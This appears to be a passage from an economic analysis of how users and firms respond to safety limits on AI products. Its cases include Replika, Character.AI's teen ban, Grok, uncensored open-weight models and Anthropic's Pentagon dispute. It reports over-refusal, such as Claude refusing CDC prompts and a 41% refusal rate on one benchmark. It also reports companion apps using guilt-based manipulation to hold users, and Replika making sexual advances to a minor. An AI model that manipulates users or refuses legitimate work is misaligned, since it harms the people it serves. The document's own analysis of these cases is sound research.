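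The best-known competitors, Midjourney and DALL·E 2, also had content rules, so the main unconstrained rival was the previous version of Stable Diffusion, which was free and which many users already had. The condition for moving to 2.0 was therefore the same as for a gun owner with several ordinary pistols, B ≥ P + L + S. P was negative because 2.0 produced better images, but S included relearning how to write prompts and rebuilding custom models. B was close to zero for someone making images alone at home.

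Hobbyists mostly kept building custom models on version 1.5, but nobody has a reliable count of how many people used each version, because copies run on private computers. Even a good count wouldn't show how much the filter mattered, because people may have gone back to 1.5 for nude images, Rutkowski's style or prompts they had spent a week refining.

Stability AI partly reversed the change about two weeks later. It trained version 2.1 further on data with a much looser filter, which let many of the wrongly excluded pictures back in. Users could also restore some missing subjects themselves, such as a celebrity, with DreamBooth, a method offered on Microsoft's page that teaches the model a particular subject from five to ten images.

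### Replika

Each Replika user talks to a single AI companion and can customize its looks and personality. Basic conversation is free, and until February 2023 subscribers could have erotic role-play with their companions. That month, after Italy's data protection authority took action over risks to children, the company tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) reports that companions that had previously taken part in such role-play now replied "let's change the subject".

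The company gave no warning of the update, and roughly half of Replika's users had made their companion a romantic partner, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026). On Replika's Reddit forum, which had 60,000 members, people described their companions as "lobotomized", and some reported suicidal thoughts. The same paper cites a Harvard Business School study which found that posts about mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65% of the forum's posts after the update.

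That is good evidence that the update caused distress, but it doesn't show how many users felt it. Forum members are probably among the most devoted users, and even so, more than 99% of the posts were about something else. It also can't show who left, because a grieving user might cancel the subscription or stay and hope the old companion comes back.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* explains the grief as a response to a change in the companion's identity. Users who felt that the update had replaced their companion with someone else mourned the old one and valued the new one less. Attachment ordinarily adds to the switching cost S, because a companion on another app would be a stranger. But when a company changes the companion, users lose some of what they were attached to even if they stay, so the limit adds to L and lowers S.

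An update in December 2020 had a similar effect, although it imposed no new limits. It accidentally wiped the history users had built up with their companions, and *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) describes the response on Reddit as grief rather than inconvenience. Users spoke of lost progress because they would have to rebuild the intimacy over time. Some of the hurt in 2023 may therefore have come from the sudden change in a familiar companion, and not only from the loss of sex.

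Other users had wanted a limit. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of Replika reviews, found complaints of uninvited sexual advances by the app. One reviewer wrote that it kept sexualizing the conversation even after learning that the user was a minor. For these users, B was positive and L was zero. Keeping erotic role-play off until a verified adult turned it on would have helped them without taking the feature away from subscribers who had paid for it.

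Replika settled on a cruder compromise in late March 2023, when it let people who had joined before February 1 switch back to the earlier version but kept the limit for newer customers. This made commercial sense because new customers had no old companion to miss. But it did little for existing users who disliked the chatbot's sexual advances, and anyone who wanted erotic role-play could still choose a different app from the start.

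Replika doesn't seem to have published any cancellation figures. The company's quick retreat suggests it feared losing subscribers, although it may also have worried about their mental health or its own reputation.

### Character.AI's age limit

Character.AI hosts more than 10 million AI characters, most of them made by its users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide after forming a romantic and sexual relationship with one of the characters. His mother sued the company in October 2024, and other families later sued too. A year after his mother sued, the company announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats by November 25, 2025, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. It settled several of the lawsuits in January 2026.

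Character.AI first limited teenagers to two hours a day, then reduced the limit. Jones reports in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that some of the heaviest users got a few extra weeks at an hour a day. After that, teenagers could still use the characters in videos and in a feature called Stories. Lawyers for the Kentucky Attorney General argued in their complaint against the company that the change left other harmful features open to children.

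Teenagers' distress at losing Character.AI resembled that of Replika's users. WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* quotes a 13-year-old who said she was losing her memories with the bots. Another teenager used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist weren't available. Karandeep Anand, the chief executive at the time, said the decision to ban minors hadn't been very hard.

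#### Checking users' ages

Character.AI can enforce an age limit only if it knows which users are under 18. Before the change, it had about 20 million monthly users, fewer than 10% of whom gave an age under 18 (Edwards, 2025, *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*). The company therefore added a model that estimates a user's age from the characters they chat with and other data (The Verge, *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*). It also uses outside services such as Persona to verify ages.

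Suppose that 2 million of the 20 million users are minors, and that the model flags 90% of minors and 5% of adults, which are invented rates.

| | Flagged as under 18 | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million minors | 1.8 million | 0.2 million |
| 18 million adults | 0.9 million | 17.1 million |

A third of the flagged users would be adults, even though the model correctly classifies 95% of adults. These flagged adults gain nothing from the limit but would have to prove their age or stop chatting, and some would probably leave to avoid handing over an identity document. A stricter model would catch more of the remaining 200,000 minors but would also flag more adults.

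Character.AI hasn't published its model's real error rates. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the platform, notes that it is easy to enter a false age and that, anecdotally, teenagers still get in. The limit may therefore have mostly affected teenagers who had given their real age.

#### Users and revenue since the limit

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, but the company's own figures don't support the conclusion that the age limit caused this by driving users away.

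The new chief executive, Colin Adams, told the court that the platform had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of two hours a day on it. That was 8 million fewer users than a year earlier. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, points out that Adams didn't say whether the company had counted the 12 million before or after the limit. If both counts used the same definition, the loss was much larger than the number of known minors, who made up at most 2 million. The other 6 million could include teenagers who had lied about their age, adults put off by the age checks, and people who disliked the new ads or lost interest.

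Revenue grew over the same period. Advertising revenue rose from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026, and subscriptions had reached $2.8 million a month. The company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Its monthly revenue of $5.3 million averaged 44 cents per user. Even if the limit caused the loss of all 8 million users, keeping them would have added $3.5 million a month at that average, less than half of what the company needed to break even. Serving them would also have added to computing costs, which made up 45% of total costs, or roughly $6 million a month, more than the company's whole revenue.

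Legal costs added to Character.AI's losses, but the company told the court that its business would have been unsustainable even without them (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). The lawsuits concerned what happened to teenagers before the limit, so an earlier limit might have saved the company money.

The platform may survive. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports a winning bid of over $32 million from a buyer that plans to keep it running. A court hearing is due on December 7 and 8. Adult users would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but the sale excludes under-18s' accounts. This exclusion followed an attempt by 42 state attorneys general to block the transfer of children's data. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of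 Child Data* that they counted more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors.

#### Where the teenagers went

Teenagers had plenty of alternatives before the limit. In a Pew Research Center (2025) survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, 64% used chatbots. According to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*, 9% had used Character.AI and 59% had used ChatGPT. In Australia, PolyBuzz, a companion app that advertises itself as unrestricted, was more popular among children than Character.AI in 2025, with a share of 1.9% against 1.3%, according to Scoop's *Australian Children Spent More Than Two Hours A Day On TikTok*.

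The best evidence on where they went comes from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026). After the limit, teenagers on Reddit asked each other for replacements, and developers of small companion apps went there to recruit them. Dennis Colley, whose app HereHaven launched in January 2026, said that people were leaving Character.AI and he'd be stupid not to take advantage of it. He said his core users were roughly 16 to 25 years old. Minh Luong said his app, OpenCharacter, got its first 10,000 users mainly through his Reddit comments and now had 100,000.

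Many of these apps check age only with a tick box. The Bureau found characters built around incest, coercion and self-harm, including one looking for a "perfect suicide partner". OpenCharacter let users connect models that would generate almost anything. Luong and another developer, Noé Campo, could read their users' private conversations, although users of Campo's app, Seewa AI, were told theirs were encrypted. A teenager who moves from Character.AI to an app like this is probably in more danger, so *a* in the displacement formula is above zero.

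It is much less clear how many teenagers moved to worse apps. Seewa AI had fewer than 400 users. Even if all 100,000 people on OpenCharacter were American teenagers who had left Character.AI because of the limit, they would equal only about 5% of the 2.1 million minors' accounts. If each of those accounts belonged to a different teenager and nobody else had moved to a worse app, the added harm to each teenager who left would have to be about 20 times the harm prevented for each one who didn't to cancel the limit's benefit. But the Bureau describes dozens of such apps, as well as larger uncensored ones, so more may have moved. Developers looking for a buyer or investors may also exaggerate their user numbers.

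Teenagers may also have turned to general chatbots, to their friends or to nothing at all. A Common Sense Media survey found that 44% of young AI users had run into a blocked tool, and that 59% of those switched to a personal device to get around the block. These were probably blocks on school networks more than age limits, but the finding suggests that many teenagers will look for a way around a restriction when there is an easy one. A better study would follow teenage users from before an age limit to several months after it, and record which apps they used and for how long.

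### Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took the opposite approach and promoted its model Grok as less restricted than its competitors. It added AI companions in July 2025, at a time when 72% of American teenagers had already tried a companion, according to MediaPost's *Controversial AI Companions Already Popular Among Teens, Report Says*. Around the start of 2026, people on the social network X used Grok to undress real people, mostly women, in photographs.

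Within weeks, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations. xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. xAI therefore ended up limiting its less restricted product too, under more pressure and in less time than if it had planned the limits from the start.

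The women in the photographs had no say in which image generator other people used. A limit would have protected them rather than the users, so it belonged almost entirely to E and gave users no reason to leave Grok. Pressure was therefore most likely to come from regulators.

It's hard to say whether loose rules won Grok lasting users. The scandal brought attention, but Grok is also built into X, which already had hundreds of millions of users, and xAI kept releasing better models. Either of those could raise use on its own. Grok is also not equally permissive about everything, since it refused some of the protein design questions in *RefusalBench*. A fair comparison would need usage figures for Grok's image tool from before the scandal and from several months after the restrictions.

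### Comparing the switching costs

Attachment to a product can make users stay after the company limits it, or it can make the limit unbearable, depending on what the company changes and whether the old version is still available.

| | What tied users to the old version | What they could use after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Prompts and custom models | The old version, permanently |
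| Replika | One companion and a shared history | A changed companion, until the company restored the old version for earlier customers |
| Character.AI, under 18 | Favorite characters and chat histories | Stories and videos, but no open-ended chat |
| Character.AI, adults | Favorite characters and chat histories | The same chats, after an age check for some |

Stability AI could not force its existing users to switch to 2.0, because a downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer decides. A developer can attract people to a more restricted version only by making it better in other ways, as Stability AI did to some extent with 2.0's larger images.

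Companion apps have much more power over their users, since the companion exists only on the company's servers. An adult who has spent a year with one character on Character.AI has a strong reason to put up with an age check. Users can export their data, according to *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), but a model on another app would answer in a different voice, even if it could read every old message.

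For teenagers, the limit removed that reason to stay. They lost open-ended chat with their characters whether they stayed or left, so moving to a rival took little more than the time to find one. Character.AI could have softened the loss by letting them keep a read-only archive or have short, supervised chats with the characters they knew best. Either would also have prolonged the attachment that worried the families and regulators, and the chats would have kept some of the original risk.

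Companies also create some of the attachment themselves. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps, including Character.AI. The Bureau reports that 37.4% of the apps' replies used some kind of emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. In a follow-up study, these tactics raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The tactics clearly work in the short run, though continuing a conversation is very different from keeping a subscription for another year. If a company relied on them to keep users after adding a safety limit, it would be manipulating users in order to protect them from another harm.

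Users become attached to the rival apps too. When someone hasn't replied for several days, Seewa AI emails them a message such as "I miss you" and mentions something from their last conversation. OpenCharacter's average user spent about 30 minutes a day on the app. A teenager who left Character.AI in November 2025 could well have had months of history with a new companion by the following spring, and would then have been reluctant to go back even if Character.AI had reopened its chats.

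## Open-weight models and versions without refusals

Many companies now use open-weight models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. Some users look for uncensored models because they want fewer refusals. Both trends increase the use of open-weight models, so people often confuse them, but only the second is defection from safety-constrained products. Most open-weight models still refuse some requests, so a company that moves to one usually keeps some safety limits.

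### Why companies choose open weights

A November 2026 report by the Republican chairmen of two US House committees found that American companies were adopting Chinese AI models because of their cost, customization and near-frontier performance (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). The report did not list avoiding refusals as a reason. The chairmen consider the trend a security risk, so they would probably have mentioned it if companies were choosing these models to avoid safety limits.

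The finding may partly reflect what the chairmen expected. In their July letter to DoorDash, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), they had already listed competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customization as likely reasons.

The companies' statements to investigators fit the list, though. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers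 nothing, since the weights are free to download.

None of this work gets easier if the model stops refusing. Airbnb is like the travel agencies in Tsoy's model, because it would be embarrassed if its assistant helped a guest commit fraud. It has also played down its reliance on Chinese models, calling its use "limited" (Cheng, 2026, *China's cheap AI flood*).

Thomson Reuters is a clearer case of a company leaving a closed model for some of its work. In August 2026 it said that an in-house model based on Qwen would take over document-review tasks from Anthropic's Claude (Fortune, 2026). Its chief technology officer argued that companies can get useful results at lower cost by specializing an open model. Other companies want to keep confidential data on their own machines. One person interviewed for an earlier Fortune (2026) article put the price of a suitable computer at about $30,000, which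 a law firm could easily afford but most individuals could not.

DoorDash's answers also give a rare estimate of switching costs. Replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but the company could switch models for most other uses almost immediately. S is therefore close to zero for much of its work, whichever kind of model it is replacing.

### How far behind, and how much cheaper

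On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). Raschka took each model's score on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis keeps for comparisons over time, and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. AI companies may have had equally good private models earlier, which would make the real gap longer.

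The gap also depends on when someone measures it. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and the gap grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out. On a separate Artificial Analysis index, Kimi was 3 points behind the leader in late October but 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models by early December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

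Other estimates are mostly longer. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* put the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can't train their models on private tests, so the longer figure is probably a better guide to the gap on unfamiliar work.

The price advantage of open-weight models is smallest among the most capable models. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). That is half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol.

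Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* shows that Kimi also uses more tokens than most comparable models. It generated 150 million in the firm's tests, against a median of 87 million. If Opus 5.5 used the median number, Kimi's output would cost about 86% as much as Opus's for the same work, not 50%.

The savings are much larger on routine work, where a smaller model is good enough. The consultancy Juniper, cited by ITPro, estimates that Chinese models typically cost 60% to 90% less than Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for many routine tasks (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). But closed models can be cheap too. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, one AI agent run typically costs 100 times as much with Anthropic's Opus 5 as with either DeepSeek's models or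 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Companies increasingly split their work, sending repetitive tasks to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. Others don't, and Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) describes companies for which Chinese models still aren't good enough to justify the saving. Interconnects AI argues that open models become very cheap substitutes once they can do a task, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. If that is right, developers of closed models can keep customers for difficult tasks even while they lose most of the routine work.

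### Usage by task

Closed models handled about 80% of traffic on the marketplace OpenRouter in mid-2025, as noted in the first section, but their lead has since shrunk a lot. In *State of AI*, a joint study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found that open-weight models were processing about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. Chinese models alone, most of them open-weight, processed at least 111 trillion of the marketplace's 210 trillion tokens in the week to November 22, 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*.

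Another company, Vercel, runs a service that passes software developers' requests to different models. Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that open-weight models processed 56% of the service's tokens in August 2026. Token share exaggerates the commercial shift because people use more of what is cheap. If closed models still cost eight times as much per token as open-weight models, as they did on OpenRouter in 2025, they would receive about 86% of the money spent through Vercel.

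OpenRouter's study also sorted requests by task. Roleplay accounted for more than half of open-weight tokens, with programming second, according to *2025 AI Ecosystem*, a summary of the study. The researchers never saw the prompts. OpenRouter ran a Google text classifier on about 0.25% of them, from customers who had agreed to share data for a discount.

This use is very different from Airbnb's customer service, and some of it probably reflects demand for models that refuse less. The roleplay category includes adult content as well as games and creative dialogue, and many closed models restrict sexual or violent stories. But roleplay also uses many tokens, because the model rereads a long conversation for each reply. A hobbyist paying out of pocket therefore has a strong reason to choose a cheap model, even if it refuses just as often. The study can't separate the two motives.

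The sample is also somewhat skewed, because a discount attracts people who care about price and people with something to hide are less likely to share their data. The task figures come from 2025, before much of the growth in business use.

OpenRouter's data doesn't include models that people run on their own computers. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* makes this point about models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, which are cheap to run at home or in an office. Many uncensored models are that small, so the data could easily miss most of their use. Nathan Lambert, who tracks open models professionally, calls all current measurements of their adoption "incredibly imprecise" (*How big is the open model economy today?*, 2026).

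### Counting uncensored models

Many people remove the refusal training from open-weight models and post the results on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security company 10a Labs, reports 3,471 original uncensored models published there between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 repackaged copies of them. About 89 new originals appeared each month until November 2025, and about 338 a month after that.

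An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), counted 11,598 uncensored models, seemingly more than three times as many. Most of the difference comes from what each team counted.

| | 10a Labs | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2026 | August 2025 |
| What counts as uncensored | A model from which someone deliberately removed safety training | Any model without proper safeguards, including one that never had any |
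| Compressed copies | Counted separately | Included in the total |
| Number found | 3,471 originals, 8,164 copies | 11,598 |
| How they searched | Keywords and the pages of known producers | Links between models and the data used to train them |
| How they checked | AI classifier, no human check | Tested a random 84, all uncensored |

The originals and copies that 10a Labs counted, plus 547 models that combine several others, add up to 12,182, very close to the earlier total. The match is partly luck, since the two studies cover different periods and use different definitions.

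The broader definition in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* includes base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to refuse requests. The most downloaded model on the paper's list, with more than 19 million downloads, is a general-purpose base model from the French company Mistral. Most people who downloaded it probably wanted a starting point for their own projects, not help with crime.

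Lin and colleagues examined 17,104 models that they could connect to one another or to known training data, and found that 11,598 of them (68%) were uncensored by their definition. Those 11,598 are about 1.7% of the more than 700,000 language models that Hugging Face hosted in June 2024, but the researchers didn't check the rest. The true share for the whole site is probably between 1.7% and 68%, and much nearer 1.7%, because the researchers started from models they already knew to be uncensored.

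By a rough estimate, fewer than 4% of the models derived from Alibaba's Qwen appear to be uncensored versions. 10a Labs traced 38% of the uncensored repositories to Chinese models, and about 80% of those to Qwen, which comes to roughly 3,800. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen in March 2026. Keyword searches miss models with uninformative names, but even if the real number of uncensored versions were three times higher, the great majority of Qwen adaptations would not be uncensored.

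### What the counts can't show

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. A company's servers may download the same model every time they restart, and a hobbyist may try ten models in an evening and keep none, but one download can also supply an app with thousands of users. Lin and colleagues cite a companion service built on an uncensored model that reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. Those figures don't show how many users had left a more restricted product.

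The number of copies is an even weaker measure of demand, because most of them are the same model compressed into a different file format to run on a particular type of computer. People compress ordinary models too. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) describes one IBM model with 18 direct descendants, 13 of which were compressed copies. The average of 2.4 copies for each original uncensored model is unremarkable by comparison.

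10a Labs also looked for software built on uncensored models, and found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub. It classed 411 of them, a quarter, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The other 1,232 could have both legitimate and harmful uses. Of all the applications, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% were programs for processing documents. A cybersecurity tool that never refuses could be equally useful to a thief and to the security tester from the first section.

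Few of these applications seem to be popular. Together they had about 11,600 stars, an average of about seven each. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to follow. An application with few stars can still do a lot of damage, since criminals have no reason to recommend their tools in public. But the figures don't support the idea that large numbers of ordinary users are leaving mainstream chatbots for these applications.

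People who switch to an "uncensored" model to avoid refusals may still encounter some. In a 2025 study cited by 10a Labs, Sokhansanj counted 8,608 such models and found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

None of the three counts includes evidence about why people wanted the models. A survey asking people who download them what they used before and what it had refused to do would be more useful for understanding defection than another count.

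### Why copies outlast the original

Like the first version of Stable Diffusion, an uncensored model keeps working for anyone who has already downloaded it. Hugging Face can remove the page where a model is posted, but other accounts may have posted the same model in other formats, other sites may host it, and an unknown number of people have it on their own drives. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to at least one of five other large platforms.

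The most popular models are likely to be the hardest to remove. Although the average was 2.4 copies, other people had made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, or more than nine each. If each page hosting a model independently had a 90% chance of being taken down, a model with no copies would have a 10% chance of remaining online, while a model with nine copies would have a 65% chance.

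Copying uncensored models is much more concentrated than producing them. At least 1,055 accounts had produced an original uncensored model, 61% of them only one, but three accounts made 52% of all the copies. Proposals to give hosting sites more responsibility could therefore start with those three. Hugging Face no longer has the profile or models of one of them, which had posted 936 copies. Removing that account may have slowed new copying, but 10a Labs says the existing copies still circulate elsewhere.

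Making uncensored models harder to install might matter more than reducing their number. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began before the surge in new uncensored models and coincided with the growth of services that make models easy to install. A difficult installation is more likely to deter a first-time user than having 3,000 models to choose from instead of 3,400.

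### When an uncensored model is a real substitute

The 93-day gap does not apply to most uncensored models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it needs about 1,500 gigabytes of memory, far more than any ordinary computer has. Producers of uncensored models concentrate on models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, which make up 41% of the uncensored models that 10a Labs found. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed the same way, needs about 4 gigabytes and runs on a decent laptop, but it is much less capable.

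Users can avoid the hardware problem by paying someone else to run the model. 10a Labs describes a company that sells access to uncensored models from $0.20 per million input tokens, a tenth of Kimi's price. Its customers depend on a business that could monitor them, cut them off or receive a court order, which removes some of the reasons for choosing open weights.

A user can use more than one model. In a made-up example, the security tester sends 1,000 requests a month. An answer from a limited closed model is worth $1 to her, and one from a small uncensored model is worth 60 cents. The table shows the total value she gets each month, before subtracting what she pays for the models.

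| Share of requests the closed model refuses | Closed model only | Uncensored model only | Uncensored model for refused requests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $980 | $600 | $992 |
| 41% | $590 | $600 | $836 |

If the closed model refuses 2% of requests, leaving it altogether would be a bad mistake, and adding a second model is worth only $12 a month, which may not be worth the trouble of installing it. At 41%, the rate *GlobeBench* found for Claude Fable 5.1, leaving would be barely worthwhile, and keeping both models is clearly better. The closed model's developer might therefore see no drop in users even if every refused request moved to an unconstrained rival. For AI, it makes more sense to apply the displacement formula to requests than to users.

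She might not need an uncensored model even for the refused requests. Other mainstream models answered the *GlobeBench* items and rare-disease cases that Fable 5 refused. For harmless requests like these, another closed model or an ordinary open-weight one is usually a better substitute than an uncensored model, because it is more capable and also answers them. An uncensored model has an advantage mainly for requests that nearly all mainstream models refuse, or for people who also want privacy.

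Some of those requests are easy. A small model can write an erotic story or a convincing scam email, so the gap in ability hardly matters to users who want these. Planning a complicated cyberattack is much harder, and a small model's mistakes could make it nearly useless for that. This difficulty offers less protection as larger open-weight models improve. The House chairmen cite an American AI developer, which reported in September 2026 that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu was as good at building cyberattacks as an American model that its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that an open-weight model could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update.

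### Weighing open weights against misuse

Open weights greatly benefit people who have no interest in avoiding refusals. Companies pay less, and can adapt a model to their own work and keep confidential data in-house. They can also keep using a downloaded model if its developer raises prices or changes the terms for newer versions. Even the House chairmen accept much of this. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that they want to restrict Chinese models in sensitive work but also recommend a national effort to build American open-weight models.

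The case against open weights is that a developer can't release them to Airbnb without also releasing them to criminals. The chairmen cite public reports that whoever broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 used an AI security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the tool had used a closed model, the model's developer would have had some chance of noticing the misuse and closing the account.

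The harm from uncensored models depends on what they can do as well as how often people misuse them. Even if only one download in a thousand leads to serious misuse, the harm could exceed the savings from the other 999 if the model is good at cyberattacks, but would be trivial if it is only good at summarizing phone calls. It therefore seems reasonable to worry much more about the few largest models than about the small, general-purpose ones, which account for many of the uncensored versions.

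The gap in ability also limits how long a closed developer's safety restrictions can prevent the most difficult kinds of misuse. If open-weight models match a new ability after three to ten months, and someone then removes their refusals, a determined attacker has to wait about that long. The delay still helps, because software companies can find and fix their own weaknesses first. They would need access to the closed model during that time, and a filter that also refuses legitimate security work would slow them down.

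## Anthropic's usage limits and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense decided to stop using Anthropic's Claude models because the company insisted on banning two uses. The Pentagon also tried to stop its contractors from buying Claude, a power ordinary customers don't have. Anthropic still went public that November in the largest stock offering on record.

### The contract and the two bans

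US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for ordinary customers, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick and attack a target by itself.

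Both bans were terms of the contract and weren't built into the software. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical way to enforce the policy. An officer who ignored the policy would have broken the contract, but the policy alone would not have made Claude refuse.

Claude's training can make it refuse some government requests. In 2025 it refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon had a separate version, Claude Gov, and Anthropic says it heard only praise from government customers for Claude's performance.

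### The ultimatum

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put similar language in all its contracts for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a company's products from its systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the bans. Using the Act would imply that Claude was essential,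 which is hard to reconcile with labeling it a danger.

Amodei published his refusal on February 26, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

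Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, under two laws. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), called it the first applied to an American company. Yet on March 4 the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, told Amodei in an email about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here." The next day the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

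### OpenAI's terms

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes the contract, which allows use "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols.

OpenAI nevertheless listed three red lines, which rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two are almost the same as Anthropic's bans. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces the list in *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*.

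The Decoder asked why the Pentagon had accepted from OpenAI what it rejected from Anthropic. OpenAI had given the Pentagon the phrase it wanted and relied partly on technology to enforce the red lines. OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and the company runs and updates classifiers that check for forbidden uses.

This arrangement seems to give OpenAI more technical control than Anthropic had. Claude Gov's monitoring tool couldn't intervene, and Anthropic couldn't see the risk scores it recorded. If the Pentagon's main fear was a supplier interfering with a model in use, OpenAI's deal should have worried it at least as much. But it's unclear what would happen if the Pentagon wanted a lawful use that crossed one of OpenAI's red lines. Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

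OpenAI told the government that its rival Anthropic should not be labeled a supply chain risk and asked it to offer the same terms to all AI companies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*.

### The arguments

The Pentagon argued that a military can't depend on software if the supplier decides which lawful uses to allow. Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. He also said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a ban. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but no commander would want to phone a supplier during an attack.

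In a second incident that added to the distrust, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the use. Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it. So for the Pentagon, most of L, the lost use, seems to have been the risk that a limit would interfere with later operations.

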